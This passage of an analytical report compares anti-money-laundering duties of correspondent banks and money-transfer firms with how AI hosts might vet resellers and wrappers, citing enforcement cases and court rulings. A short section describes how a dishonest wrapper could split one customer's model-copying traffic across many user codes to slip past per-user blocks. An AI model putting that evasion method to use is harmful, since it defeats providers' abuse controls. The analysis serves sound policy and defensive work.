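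American law goes further for some foreign banks. The rule, 31 CFR 1010.610, implements section 312 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001. Every US bank must assess the risk of its foreign correspondent accounts and periodically compare their activity with what it expected. According to the Federal Reserve's *Due Diligence Programs for Correspondent Accounts for Foreign Financial Institutions*, a section of the manual for US bank examiners, enhanced checks apply to a foreign bank that has:

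- an offshore licence, which bars it from serving the citizens of the country that issued it or from using the local currency;
- a licence from a country that an international body has designated as non-cooperative on money laundering, if the US representative agreed;
- a licence from a country that the US Treasury has singled out for special measures.

For a payable-through account at one of these banks, the US bank must take reasonable steps to learn who has authority to direct transactions, where the money comes from and who ultimately owns it. It must also determine whether the foreign bank provides accounts to other foreign banks that use the US account. If so, the US bank must take reasonable steps to obtain the information it needs to assess the risk, including those banks' names where appropriate. If the foreign bank's shares aren't publicly traded, the US bank must identify everyone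 who owns 10 per cent or more, counting members of a family as one person. Its procedures must also cover what to do when it can't get the information it needs, including when to refuse or close the account, suspend transactions or report suspicious activity.

The duty to ask about nested banks therefore depends on the respondent's licence. American International's offshore licence would have triggered it. Standard Bank (Jersey) would not have triggered it if it had an ordinary licence from a country on neither list, although a separate American ban on serving shell banks, even indirectly, would now cover Hanover. A nested bank with a real office but poor controls could still go unexamined if its respondent's licence does not trigger the duty. The Wolfsberg questionnaire partly fills this gap because it includes a question about downstream banks that correspondents can put to every respondent.

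Securities firms have a lighter duty than banks. They often hold omnibus accounts, in which an intermediary mixes many clients' investments. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, explains the duty in its guidance *Application of the Regulations Requiring Special Due Diligence Programs* (2006). A securities firm must vet a foreign intermediary but generally need not look through the account to the institutions behind it.

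### Cutting off a foreign bank under section 311

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury order American banks to act against a foreign institution, instead of leaving each bank to decide. It must first find reasonable grounds for concluding that the institution is "of primary money laundering concern". It can make the same finding about a country, a class of transactions or a type of account. The law firm Cooley's *FinCEN's NPRM Signals an Expanded Use of Section 311* lists five special measures that can follow:

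1. Record and report certain transactions.
2. Collect information on beneficial owners.
3. Collect information on certain payable-through accounts.
4. Collect information on certain correspondent accounts.
5. Refuse correspondent or payable-through accounts, or accept them only on conditions.

In October 2025, FinCEN used the fifth special measure against Huione Group, a financial conglomerate in Phnom Penh that it accused of laundering money from North Korean cyber thefts and from investment scams. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) bars American banks from keeping a correspondent account for Huione. It also requires special due diligence on other foreign banks' accounts, to stop Huione from using those accounts indirectly.

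Huione then changed its name, according to FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026). By November 2025, H-Pay signs had replaced Huione Pay signs at its headquarters and several branches, and a Huione hotline was referring callers to H-Pay's app. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay and any "successor entity". Its case relies partly on non-public information, but anyone could find much of the evidence it describes by comparing premises, logos and customer service. An AI host could look for similar evidence that a banned reseller has reopened.

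Collecting more information isn't always enough. FinCEN suspects the United Arab Emirates branches of Egypt's Banque Misr of moving money for Iran, and in August 2026 it proposed the fifth measure against them. National Law Review's *Operation Economic Outcast* explains that FinCEN rejected the first four measures because Iranian front companies exist to hide their owners. The proposal would also affect honest customers. FinCEN estimated that the branches had moved about $1.8 billion for 103 companies in the suspected network, but acknowledged that the branches probably do legitimate business too, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes to Designate Banque Misr UAE*.

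No public authority can issue such an order about an AI reseller's customer checks. A host could achieve part of the effect by contract. It could name the resellers it has banned and require its aggregators to refuse them and search for them among existing customers.

### Which AI products give direct access

The banking rules suggest three questions about an AI product. Does the end user in effect reach the model directly? Can the host tell users apart? Can the host cut off one user without cutting off the others? The answers differ for three common products.

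| Product | Direct access | Telling users apart | Cutting off one user | Closest banking arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin chat wrapper | Yes | Only by the codes the wrapper sends | Only if the codes are honest and lasting | Payable-through account |
| Aggregator, with the customer's own provider key | Yes | Yes, by key | Yes, by disabling the key | Direct account with the host |
| Tax assistant | Very little, if it restricts requests | By codes, if the company sends them | By code, or by asking the company | Ordinary correspondent account |

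A thin chat wrapper puts its own name on a text box and passes nearly everything users type to the host's model. Its customers can use the model almost as the host's own customers can, but the host has checked only the wrapper. OpenAI's verification of API customers does not change this, because it covers the organisation and not its individual users, according to an analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025).

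The payable-through rule would therefore be a sensible template for the wrapper's contract. The host would have to satisfy itself that the wrapper had checked its users and could supply information about them on request. The amount of checking required should depend on the AI model. A working payment card might be enough for an older model, but a wrapper around a model like Claude Fable should know who its users are.

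The wrapper should also have to send a code for each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes, which it calls safety identifiers, but does not require them. OpenAI can block a code when it is highly confident that the user behind it has broken its rules. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how an intermediary that connects apps to many models forwards the codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In this respect, the codes serve some of the same purpose as payer information in a bank payment.

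When an aggregator's user connects their own Anthropic key, responsibility for checking that customer belongs with Anthropic, which opened the account, can see how the key is used, and can disable it without affecting anyone else. The aggregator resembles software for giving instructions to one's own bank. The key's owner may still be a wrapper with users of its own, and the same questions then apply to that wrapper. If the aggregator switches to its own account whenever a customer's key fails, a user whose key Anthropic has disabled could also regain access, mixed in with the aggregator's ordinary traffic.

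The tax assistant's customers enter their income and expenses. The company's program writes the request to the model and puts the answer into a form. Because the company gives the instructions, as the Accra bank does in an ordinary correspondent account, the host can concentrate on vetting the company. The host should check that the product is as narrow as the company claims. If the assistant has a chat box, a tester could ask it to write a computer virus or translate a novel. If it complies, it is a general chatbot, and the host should treat it as a thin wrapper.

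The American rule requires banks to ask about nested banks mainly when the respondent has a risky licence. For AI products, it would make more sense to ask about a reseller's customers whenever outsiders use the model, because a general chatbot from a well-known software company gives its users as much access to the model as one from an unknown firm.

### Filters, anonymous users and false codes

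A wrapper may prevent misuse well even if it knows nothing about its users. For example, a free health chatbot might require no login, refuse questions outside medicine, and delete conversations after an hour. A bank with no customer records would fail any inspection, but this chatbot's filter might prevent more misuse than a passport check would, because it acts on the request itself. If the filter misses something, though, nobody can find the user or review what else they asked. OpenAI lets apps use a session code to identify people who haven't logged in, but users who can start a new session can escape a block. A host could reasonably accept anonymous users on a weaker model with a strict filter and refuse them on its strongest model.

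If one customer of a dishonest wrapper sends 3,000 requests a day to copy a model, the wrapper could spread them over 100 codes. Each code would then show 30 requests a day, which is ordinary use. Test accounts can expose a wrapper that gives one tester several codes, but the wrapper might split requests this way only for its best customers.

Honest apps have trouble too. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns them that a block works only if they stop the blocked person from opening a new account, and that OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual code. If an app is convinced that OpenAI blocked an innocent user, its obvious remedy is to give that user a new code. A dishonest app would do the same for a guilty user, and OpenAI can't tell the two cases apart from the codes. An appeal process would help if the app had kept enough information about the user to support the appeal.

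The whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations, so a wrapper's operator has a reason to remove abusive users itself. The threat is much weaker against a reseller that can open another account the next day than against an established company with customers to lose.

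## Correspondent banks held to account for their respondents' customers

Regulators have fined correspondent banks over their respondents' customers, sometimes more than a billion dollars, but American courts usually dismiss the suits that victims bring. The banks are in a similar position to a host that cannot see a dishonest wrapper's users and might argue that nobody should punish it for what they do.

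### HSBC and the cash from Mexico

HSBC Mexico kept a correspondent account with its American sister bank, HSBC Bank USA, and also sold it surplus dollar banknotes. Part of the surplus came from drug traffickers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted when it settled the case, describes how Colombian cartels turned dollars they had earned in the United States into pesos at home:

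1. Couriers smuggled the cash into Mexico, where the cartels expected laxer controls.
2. Brokers bought it at a discount with pesos from Colombian businessmen who wanted foreign goods.
3. Traffickers deposited the cash at HSBC Mexico, hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, in boxes that fitted the teller windows exactly.
4. The brokers wired the money to American exporters, often through HSBC Mexico's account at HSBC Bank USA, and the exporters shipped the goods to Colombia.

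Traffickers laundered at least $881 million through HSBC Bank USA, much of it this way.

In April 2006 FinCEN warned banks that smugglers were taking drug cash to Mexico and returning it through financial institutions. That July, HSBC's banknotes business stopped its regular monthly monitoring of HSBC affiliates. HSBC Bank USA kept Mexico in the lowest of its four risk categories until May 2009. Its automated system generally skipped wires from low-risk countries, so it did not monitor more than $670 billion in wires from HSBC Mexico. In early 2008 four employees were reviewing the 13,000 to 15,000 alerts that the system did produce each month, which gave them about three minutes per alert if they did nothing else.

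HSBC Bank USA never vetted HSBC Mexico, because its written policy exempted affiliates, although American law has no such exemption. Vetting could have uncovered a 2006 internal audit showing that more than half of the files for HSBC Mexico's Cayman Islands accounts lacked proper customer information. HSBC Mexico also had 675 accounts that were due to be closed on suspicion of money laundering but were still open in 2009.

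HSBC's head office in London knew about the Mexican problems, but HSBC Bank USA learned of them only in 2010. When the US bank's compliance chief asked why nobody had told her, her counterpart in London replied that HSBC did not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another". The US bank's ignorance was no defence, because the law had required it to find out. It admitted willfully failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program and to establish due diligence for foreign correspondent accounts.

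HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for five years on condition that the bank reformed. The settlement also covered payments that HSBC affiliates had disguised for customers in Iran, Sudan and other sanctioned countries.

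An AI host could repeat HSBC Bank USA's mistake by assuming that a reseller is safe. For example, Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from logging. That may be sensible for a manufacturer whose own staff use the model, but it is riskier for a company that resells access.

### Deutsche Bank, Danske Estonia and FBME

HSBC Bank USA did too little to learn about its respondent. Deutsche Bank, by contrast, had rated two of its respondents high-risk and kept their accounts open for years.

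One such respondent was the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. Many of the branch's customers lived outside Estonia. News organisations reported in 2018 that it had helped rich Russians move money abroad, largely through anonymous shell companies. According to the New York regulator's order, as quoted in OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks*, Deutsche Bank cleared more than $267 billion for the branch between 2007 and 2015. At least $150 billion of this came from Russia and other former Soviet states.

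The other respondent, FBME, was registered in Tanzania and operated from Cyprus. *Deutsche Bank eagerly took on clients dumped by JP Morgan Chase* (Berthelsen, 2020) reports that Deutsche Bank processed about $618 billion for it. By 2005 Deutsche Bank considered FBME high-risk, and in some years its systems flagged suspicious FBME transactions more than twice a week. Deutsche Bank sometimes admonished FBME and demanded information about its clients, but dropped it only in 2014, after the US Treasury had named FBME a primary money laundering concern over alleged work for organised crime and terrorist groups. FBME disputed the allegations. JPMorgan had dropped FBME five years before Deutsche Bank did, after growing frustrated with its explanations of certain transactions.

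JPMorgan also cut off the Estonian branch in 2013 because so many of its client accounts were domiciled outside Estonia. Deutsche Bank stayed until October 2015. According to Bloomberg Law's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup* (2020), the bank's own staff had pointed to the risk more than half a decade earlier.

Danske had made the problem harder to see by misleading its American correspondents about the branch's customers and controls. For this, it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to conspiring to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion. But Deutsche Bank did not need accurate information from Danske to notice its own alerts.

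In July 2020 Deutsche Bank agreed to pay New York a $150 million penalty. Linda Lacewell, the state's financial regulator, said the bank had not adequately monitored customers it had itself judged high-risk, according to Axios' *Deutsche Bank pays New York $150 million for dealings with Jeffrey Epstein* (2020). The penalty also covered the accounts of Epstein, a convicted sex offender who was a direct customer of the bank.

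Three years later the US Federal Reserve penalised Deutsche Bank over the same Estonian account. Its *Order to Cease and Desist* cites the high risk ratings, the many suspicious-activity reports about the branch's clients, and the serious concerns senior compliance staff had raised in 2013 and 2014. Deutsche Bank had therefore been reporting suspicious payments to the authorities while continuing to process them. The bank consented to the order without admitting or denying the allegations.

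German prosecutors, by contrast, closed their criminal investigation in the Danske case for lack of evidence but fined Deutsche Bank €13.5 million for filing suspicious-activity reports late, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

### Westpac and the audits that found nothing wrong

Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, admitted more than 23 million breaches of the country's anti-money-laundering law. Most were failures to report international transfers on time. Ninety-six of the breaches concerned correspondent banking, half for inadequate preliminary risk assessments of respondents and half for inadequate due diligence assessments.

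In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Westpac Banking Corporation* (2020), Justice Beach's reasons on those 96 breaches describe risks rather than any particular crime by a respondent's customer. Westpac had not properly monitored the Australian-dollar accounts it held for foreign banks, and it had let some of those banks send payments for their own customers through its infrastructure, much like a payable-through account. Consultants later examined the unreported transfers of four respondents and one other institution, and their review led to four suspicious-matter reports.

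Westpac had good reason to think its checks on respondents were adequate. An outside reviewer had approved them in 2012. AUSTRAC, the regulator that later sued, had inspected them in 2016 and made seven recommendations without finding a breach. Beach accepted that the breaches were not deliberate and that Westpac's belief in its own compliance was "not unreasonable". He still called the breaches serious, partly because Westpac had not adequately carried out the recommendations.

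In October 2020 he approved a penalty of A$1.3 billion for all the breaches together, which the Library of Congress' *Australia* (2020) converts to about US$919 million. It was then the highest civil penalty in Australian history, according to AUSTRAC's *Westpac ordered to pay $1.3 billion penalty*.

If a future law followed the Australian one, an AI host could therefore not rely on a clean audit of a reseller to protect it, though the audit would be evidence of good faith. Beach counted Westpac's cooperation and improvements in its favour, but he thought a small penalty would lead other banks to see careless compliance as an acceptable business cost.

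### What the penalties were for

None of these regulators had to prove that the correspondent had joined in a customer's crime. They punished the bank's own failures to assess a respondent, watch its payments or act on what it saw. JPMorgan's history with FBME and Danske Estonia fits this reading. JPMorgan had moved money for both respondents before it left, but New York punished the bank that stayed. This is weak evidence, because American prosecutors were still examining JPMorgan's role with Danske in 2020.

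The amounts are harder to read, because most of the penalties also covered other misconduct.

| Penalty | Other misconduct it covered | Part for correspondent failures |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC forfeiture, $1.256 billion | Sanctions breaches | Probably $881 million, including the banknote business |
| HSBC civil penalties, $665 million | Wider weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering program | Not stated |
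| Deutsche Bank, New York, $150 million | Epstein's accounts | Not stated |
| Deutsche Bank, Federal Reserve, $186.4 million | Failure to fix problems under earlier orders | $46.2 million, for Danske Estonia |
| Westpac, A$1.3 billion | Late reports, lost records, poor monitoring of 262 of its own customers | Not stated |

HSBC's forfeiture is the best evidence against this reading. The sum equals the $881 million that traffickers laundered plus the $375 million that HSBC owed the Treasury for sanctions breaches. The customers' crimes therefore seem to have determined the amount, even though HSBC was not charged with them. Such crimes probably also influence which banks regulators investigate. Agents found HSBC Mexico's accounts while tracking drug money, and a bank with equally poor controls but no cartel among its respondents' customers might have escaped notice.

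The Westpac case shows that a regulator can collect a very large penalty without such a crime. The maximum penalty for the 96 correspondent breaches was between A$1.6 billion and A$2 billion, more than the bank paid for all its breaches. Beach, however, saw limited use in multiplying the number of breaches by the maximum for each.

### When a bank owes care to strangers

These penalties went to governments. To get compensation, a person harmed by a respondent's customer has to sue, and a negligence suit first requires a duty of care.

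In *Eisenberg v. Wachovia Bank* (2002), the victim of an investment fraud sued the fraudster's bank, arguing that it should have noticed the scheme. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, applying Virginia law, held that a bank's duty of care comes from its relationship with its customer and does not extend to strangers the customer deals with. Otherwise, a bank that opened an account could owe a duty to everyone the account holder later cheated.

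American courts have applied the same rule to a correspondent. In *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2012), victims of rockets that Hezbollah fired into Israel in 2006 sued American Express Bank, the Lebanese bank's correspondent in New York. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected the negligence claim because New York banks have no duty to protect non-customers from customers' deliberate wrongs. The rule covers physical injuries as well as lost money.

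Banks in New York generally have no duty to protect non-customers from fraud by their customers, but there are exceptions. David Schick, a New York lawyer, stole from investors whose money he held in client accounts. Cheques on these accounts bounced, which should not happen if a lawyer keeps clients' money intact, and New York required banks to report such cheques. In *Lerner v. Fleet Bank* (2006), the Second Circuit let the investors pursue negligence claims. A bank may normally assume that someone managing others' money is honest, but it must make reasonable inquiries once the facts strongly suggest theft. The claim that the banks had knowingly helped the fraud failed, because the bounced cheques were evidence only that the banks might have suspected something.

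In 2023 a federal trial judge in New York also let Epstein's victims pursue negligence claims against Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan. The victims alleged that the banks had given him services outside routine banking. Deutsche Bank settled for $75 million, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

A thin wrapper's customers don't normally hold anyone's money in trust, so Lerner's exception would rarely apply directly to an AI host. A court may still find the exception's logic appealing, because it requires a bank to respond to warning signs it already has but not to search for crime in general.

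### What counts as helping a customer's crime

A victim can avoid the duty problem by claiming that the bank aided and abetted the wrongdoer, which generally requires that the bank knew of the wrong and gave it substantial help. The best-developed American law on aiding and abetting concerns terrorism. Under the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act of 2016, Americans injured by a designated terrorist organisation can sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to the attack.

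In *Kaplan v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2021), American victims of the same Hezbollah rockets sued the Lebanese bank itself. They alleged that several of its customers were Hezbollah affiliates, that public statements had revealed this, and that the bank had exempted them from declaring where large cash deposits came from. The Second Circuit reversed a trial judge's dismissal of the case. It held that the bank could be liable without knowing about a particular attack if it was generally aware that it was playing a part in Hezbollah's violence. The victims still had to prove their allegations, but the alleged exemptions helped suggest that the bank had known whom it was serving.

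Two years later the US Supreme Court made such cases harder. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by the Islamic State in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated the Islamic State like their other users. Without a link to a specific attack, a defendant can be liable only if its help is so systematic that it assists every attack.

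The justices left room for a different result when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. They cited a 1943 case about a company that kept selling a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice would use. An AI model restricted to approved partners because of what it can do in a cyberattack may be closer to morphine than to a social network.

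In *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank* (2025), the Second Circuit applied Taamneh to banks. Americans injured in Afghanistan between 2011 and 2016, and victims' families, sued Deutsche Bank, Standard Chartered and Danske, alleging that the banks' customers had sent the proceeds of tax fraud and money laundering to terrorists. The court upheld the dismissal of their case. According to JURIST's *US federal court upholds dismissal of terror victims’ claims against global banks*, the judges acknowledged that the banks might have been indifferent or even negligent but held that "indifference is not enough". They required a "concrete nexus" between the bank's conduct and an attack, according to the law firm Freshfields. Widespread laundering for terrorists did not by itself show that some of the money had paid for violence.

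According to a commentary published by Chambers, a legal directory, the ruling protects ordinary banking even when the bank knows that customers use it for improper purposes. That is probably right if the bank knows about the misuse only in general terms, but it would be risky advice for a bank that knows which payment will fund an attack.

Victims have also sued under the Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act, which has an easier standard of knowledge. It covers people who knowingly benefit from taking part in a venture that they knew or should have known was engaged in trafficking. In *Mueller v. Deutsche Bank* (2026), the plaintiffs alleged that the bank had served both al-Qaeda-affiliated fundraisers in Europe and Iraqi banks controlled by the Islamic State. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of every claim on 3 August 2026, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that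 represented the bank. Even under the easier standard, victims must show that the bank took part in a venture.

### Why a broken banking rule gives victims no claim

American courts have refused to let victims sue a bank for breaking the anti-money-laundering rules. In *AmSouth Bank v. Dale* (2004), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the Bank Secrecy Act creates no private right to sue. Such a right exists only if Congress intended it, and the act's purpose is to give the government records and reports that help its investigations. The act leaves enforcement to regulators and prosecutors.

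Lawyers have tried to use the same rules indirectly, as proof of how careful a bank should be. A federal judge in New York rejected this in *In re Agape Litigation* (2010), a suit by victims of a Ponzi scheme against the schemer's bank. Since the act gave the victims no right to sue, he saw no reason to base a duty of care on its monitoring requirements.

Regulators and victims can therefore get opposite results from similar failures. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty to breaking American anti-money-laundering law in 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. In March 2026 a federal trial judge in New York rejected terrorism victims' claims that Binance had aided attacks, as Freshfields' *Another Court Rejects ATA Claims After the Second Circuit’s Decision* reports. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns banks that *Ashley* may offer them little comfort, because the government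 can act on much less detailed allegations.

This limits the use of banking rules as a benchmark of care for AI companies. The rules can help a court decide what a careful firm would have done, but they do not establish that the firm owed the victim a duty. An injured person would need another source for that duty, such as a statute, a contract or an exception like Lerner's. Once a duty exists, banking practice becomes much more useful, because a host that says nobody can vet thousands of intermediaries would have to explain why correspondent banks do it.

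### What an AI provider is better off knowing

Suppose a host serves a reseller with 4,000 customers, and one of them uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the host in the United States. The hospital's chances would depend heavily on what the host knew and did before the break-in. No court has decided such a case, so the assessments below are inferences from the banking and platform cases.

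| Before the attack | The hospital's likely position |
|---|---|
| The host knew that some of the reseller's customers probably break the law | Weak, because this knowledge is as general as Twitter's |
| The host's software flagged the attacker's requests, but nobody read the alerts | Weak on aiding and abetting; possible in negligence if the court finds a duty |
| Staff read the alerts, identified the target and kept serving the account | Much stronger, because the host knowingly continued to help with a particular crime |
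| Staff also switched off the reseller's filters to keep its business | Strongest, because the exemption resembles the Lebanese bank's special treatment |

The second row is the least certain. A court would have to decide whether a classifier's output counts as the company's knowledge when no employee has seen it. If the host's contract with the reseller promises human review, the hospital would ask why none took place.

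By vetting a reseller, a host mostly learns who owns the company, what it checks and how quickly it answers questions. It learns little about any individual attacker. Knowledge that could make the host liable comes mainly from monitoring, customer complaints and reports from other firms, and the host gets some of that knowledge whether or not it vets resellers.

Still, vetting resellers can add to a host's legal risk. If a host finds out that a reseller checks nobody and keeps serving it, the host's own records become evidence against it, whereas a host that never asked can truthfully deny knowing. American law also sometimes imposes a duty on a firm that volunteers to protect others and does so carelessly, for example if people relied on its promise. A host that advertises that it screens every reseller therefore takes more risk than one that screens without advertising it.

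Online services faced this problem in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory publication that it carried without reviewing. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. Prodigy therefore faced more legal risk than CompuServe even though it did more to control what users posted. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services from such claims whether or not they moderate. It is unsettled whether section 230 covers text that an AI model writes.

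A company cannot safely rely on deliberate ignorance either. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that a company counts as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A host that receives three credible warnings about a reseller and tells its staff not to investigate would have trouble denying knowledge. Merely failing to ask usually does not count as knowledge.

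Banks also have reason to vet their respondents because regulators can punish them for failing to. HSBC Bank USA's ignorance of its Mexican affiliate did not protect it from the Justice Department, though it might have helped against a victim who had to prove knowledge. No American regulator can impose a comparable penalty on an AI host for failing to vet a reseller. The host still faces private suits, in which knowledge hurts it, but has no public duty that penalizes ignorance.

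A host can reduce the danger by collecting only information it is prepared to act on. Before it sends a reseller a questionnaire, it can decide who will read the answers, which answers will lead to restrictions, and how soon those restrictions will follow. It should record its reason whenever it keeps serving a reseller after a warning. Deutsche Bank's compliance staff asked the right questions about Danske Estonia, but the bank kept the account open, and its records of their concerns became evidence against it.

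## Western Union, MoneyGram and liability for agents

A correspondent bank deals with another bank that has its own name, licence and systems, whereas Western Union and MoneyGram reach most of their customers through shops that use the company's sign and computers. Both companies admitted to aiding fraud by continuing to serve shops that their own staff had identified as corrupt.

### How a shop becomes the company's counter

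MoneyGram had about 275,000 locations in 190 countries when it settled with American prosecutors. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2012), independent owners run these outlets, usually alongside another business, and earn a commission on each transfer. Suppose a woman in Ohio sends $1,000 to her brother in Toronto:

1. She fills in a form at a shop in Ohio and hands over the cash and a fee. The clerk enters the details in MoneyGram's central database and gives her a reference number.
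2. Her brother goes to a shop in Toronto. The clerk there finds the transfer in the database, examines his identity document, which MoneyGram requires for $900 or more, and records its number.
3. The Toronto shop pays him, perhaps ten minutes after his sister paid.
4. MoneyGram takes the money from the Ohio shop's bank account about two business days later and credits the Toronto shop's account.

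MoneyGram can refuse or reverse the transfer until the brother has his money. But it relies on the Toronto clerk to look at the document and record it truthfully. A corrupt clerk can type in an invented name and pay a swindler.

Under FATF's Recommendation 14, countries must license or register money-transfer companies. Countries must also license or register the companies' agents, or require each company to keep a current list of its agents for the authorities. Each company must include its agents in its own anti-money-laundering programme and monitor whether they comply with it.

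American law places duties on both the money-transfer company and its agents. Under FinCEN's *Guidance on Existing AML Program Rule Compliance Obligations for MSB Principals* (2016), the company, or principal, must identify its agents' owners, watch for changes in the agents' business, and evaluate how the agents apply its policies. It should consider whether an owner has criminal connections, what markets the agent serves and how much activity to expect, and it should have procedures for ending an agent's contract. The company and the agent can divide this work by contract, but doing so relieves neither of liability.

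A commentary published on JD Supra concludes that principals are ultimately liable for their agents' activities. FinCEN's text is narrower, because it makes the principal liable for its own programme, which must cover the agents. MoneyGram's 2012 agreement fits the narrower reading. The company accepted responsibility for its officers, directors and employees, but did not list agents. Prosecutors relied on what MoneyGram's staff knew about particular shops.

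### MoneyGram and the Toronto shops

The scammers called or wrote to people and posed as relatives in trouble, or promised a lottery prize in return for an advance fee. The victim sent money to an invented name and gave the scammer the reference number. The scammer took the number to a corrupt agent, who entered false identity details, kept a share and handed over the rest.

Victims usually reported the fraud to MoneyGram within days, and its fraud department counted the reports against each agent. From 2004 to 2009 MoneyGram received 63,814 reports about transfers paid out in the United States and Canada, with losses of about $128 million. A small team could have reviewed the agents with the most reports. The Department of Justice found that 264 agents each had more than 50 reports, and together they accounted for over $75 million of the losses.

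James Ugoh, a MoneyGram agent, came to control 12 outlets in Toronto. A MoneyGram manager noticed an "unusually high" number of complaints about his first shop in August 2004, and that month the company let him open two more. It approved another eight by March 2008. It threw a party in his honour, paid him a $70,000 bonus to renew his contract, and raised his commission a month after its internal report ranked his first shop highest for fraud. His outlets closed in February 2009, when Toronto police searched them. By then MoneyGram had received 1,733 complaints about them, covering $3.3 million.

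Those outlets had received $27.8 million from the United States since 2005, and Ugoh said nearly all of it came from fraud. If he was right, victims had reported only about an eighth of that money.

MoneyGram's fraud department could not close an outlet without approval from sales executives, who rarely gave it. In April 2007 the department asked to close 32 Canadian outlets, three of them Ugoh's. The company's senior director of anti-money laundering called them "the worst of the worst", but senior executives kept every one open. The director also refused to audit some corrupt outlets because he thought his staff would be in physical danger there.

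MoneyGram did not act on other warnings. In January 2007 an employee discovered that corrupt agents were making out MoneyGram cheques to a few launderers instead of the supposed recipients. The launderers' bank offered to call whenever somebody tried to deposit one, so that MoneyGram could stop payment. MoneyGram did not accept the offer, and the scheme continued into 2009.

### Western Union's high-volume agents

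Western Union handled more fraud and was similarly neglectful. It received more than 550,000 fraud complaints between January 2004 and August 2015, about transfers worth over $632 million, according to SecurityWeek. The complaints were again concentrated in a few places. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, found from Western Union's own documents that 137 of 17,710 locations in Mexico accounted for more than 80 per cent of reported fraud there in 2012.

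In 2004 Western Union's security department proposed, in effect, automatically suspending any agent that paid out 15 reported frauds in 120 days. The company did not adopt the rule, which would have led to action against more than 2,000 agents by 2012, according to the Department of Justice's *Western Union Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Consumer Fraud Violations, Forfeits $586 Million*.

The commercial pressure was clearest with a Los Angeles agent whose company sent over $310 million to China in five years. The FBI said half of this was sent illegally, split into small amounts to avoid reporting rules and with false identification. The local US attorney said Western Union had known about the illegal conduct for at least five years and that employees had fought to keep the agent because of the volume of business. In January 2017 Western Union agreed to forfeit $586 million and admitted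 aiding and abetting wire fraud and willfully failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme.

### The compliance chief's penalty

In December 2014 FinCEN also assessed a $1 million penalty personally against Thomas Haider, MoneyGram's chief compliance officer until 2008, and the government sued to collect it and to bar him from the industry. Haider argued that the duty to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme rests on the company, so an employee cannot be fined for its failure. In January 2016 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

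Haider settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at any money transmitter. He accepted responsibility for failing to close outlets despite strong signs of complicity, for failing to adopt a policy on closing them, and for a programme that kept the fraud department's complaint counts from the analysts who reported suspicious activity to the government.

Haider's settlement is open to criticism because MoneyGram admitted that sales executives had blocked agent closures. Penalizing a compliance chief who could not overrule them would do little to deter similar failures. The government argued that Haider had that power and did not use it. Because he settled, no court decided how much power he had.

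### Thresholds for review and closure

The two companies considered or adopted several numerical rules over 14 years, and regulators imposed others.

| Date | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, Western Union | Suspend after 15 fraud reports in 120 days | Never adopted |
| March 2007, MoneyGram | Terminate after 15 reports in three months, 20 in six months or 40 in a year | Sales never approved it |
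| November 2008, MoneyGram | Terminate above 1 per cent of all reports worldwide, about 270 a year | Not consistently enforced before April 2009 |
| October 2009, FTC order on MoneyGram | Investigate after two complaints in 30 days, or if complaints reach 5 per cent of a location's monthly transfers | FTC alleged that MoneyGram skipped some reviews |
| April 2013, MoneyGram's internal guidelines | Suspend above 75 per cent fraud, terminate above 90 per cent | FTC alleged a breach of the 2009 order |
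| November 2018, agreement with prosecutors | Suspend if reported and linked fraud exceeds 5 per cent of value in each of three months | In force until May 2021 |

The November 2008 rule was too lenient. It also measured each agent's fraud against the worldwide total, so an agent could generate more fraud without penalty whenever fraud elsewhere grew.

The Department of Justice's *Amendment to and Extension of Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2018) required MoneyGram to add up three amounts for each location every month: transfers that a customer reported as fraud, other transfers to the same suspected fraudster, and other transfers from a victim who had reported fraud twice within 30 days. If a shop paid out $100,000 in a month and these amounts were $2,000, $3,000 and $1,000, its fraud rate would be 6 per cent. After three such months in a row, the shop would be suspended until MoneyGram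 had completed a review. Counting linked transfers partly corrects for victims who never complain.

### Remedies and refunds

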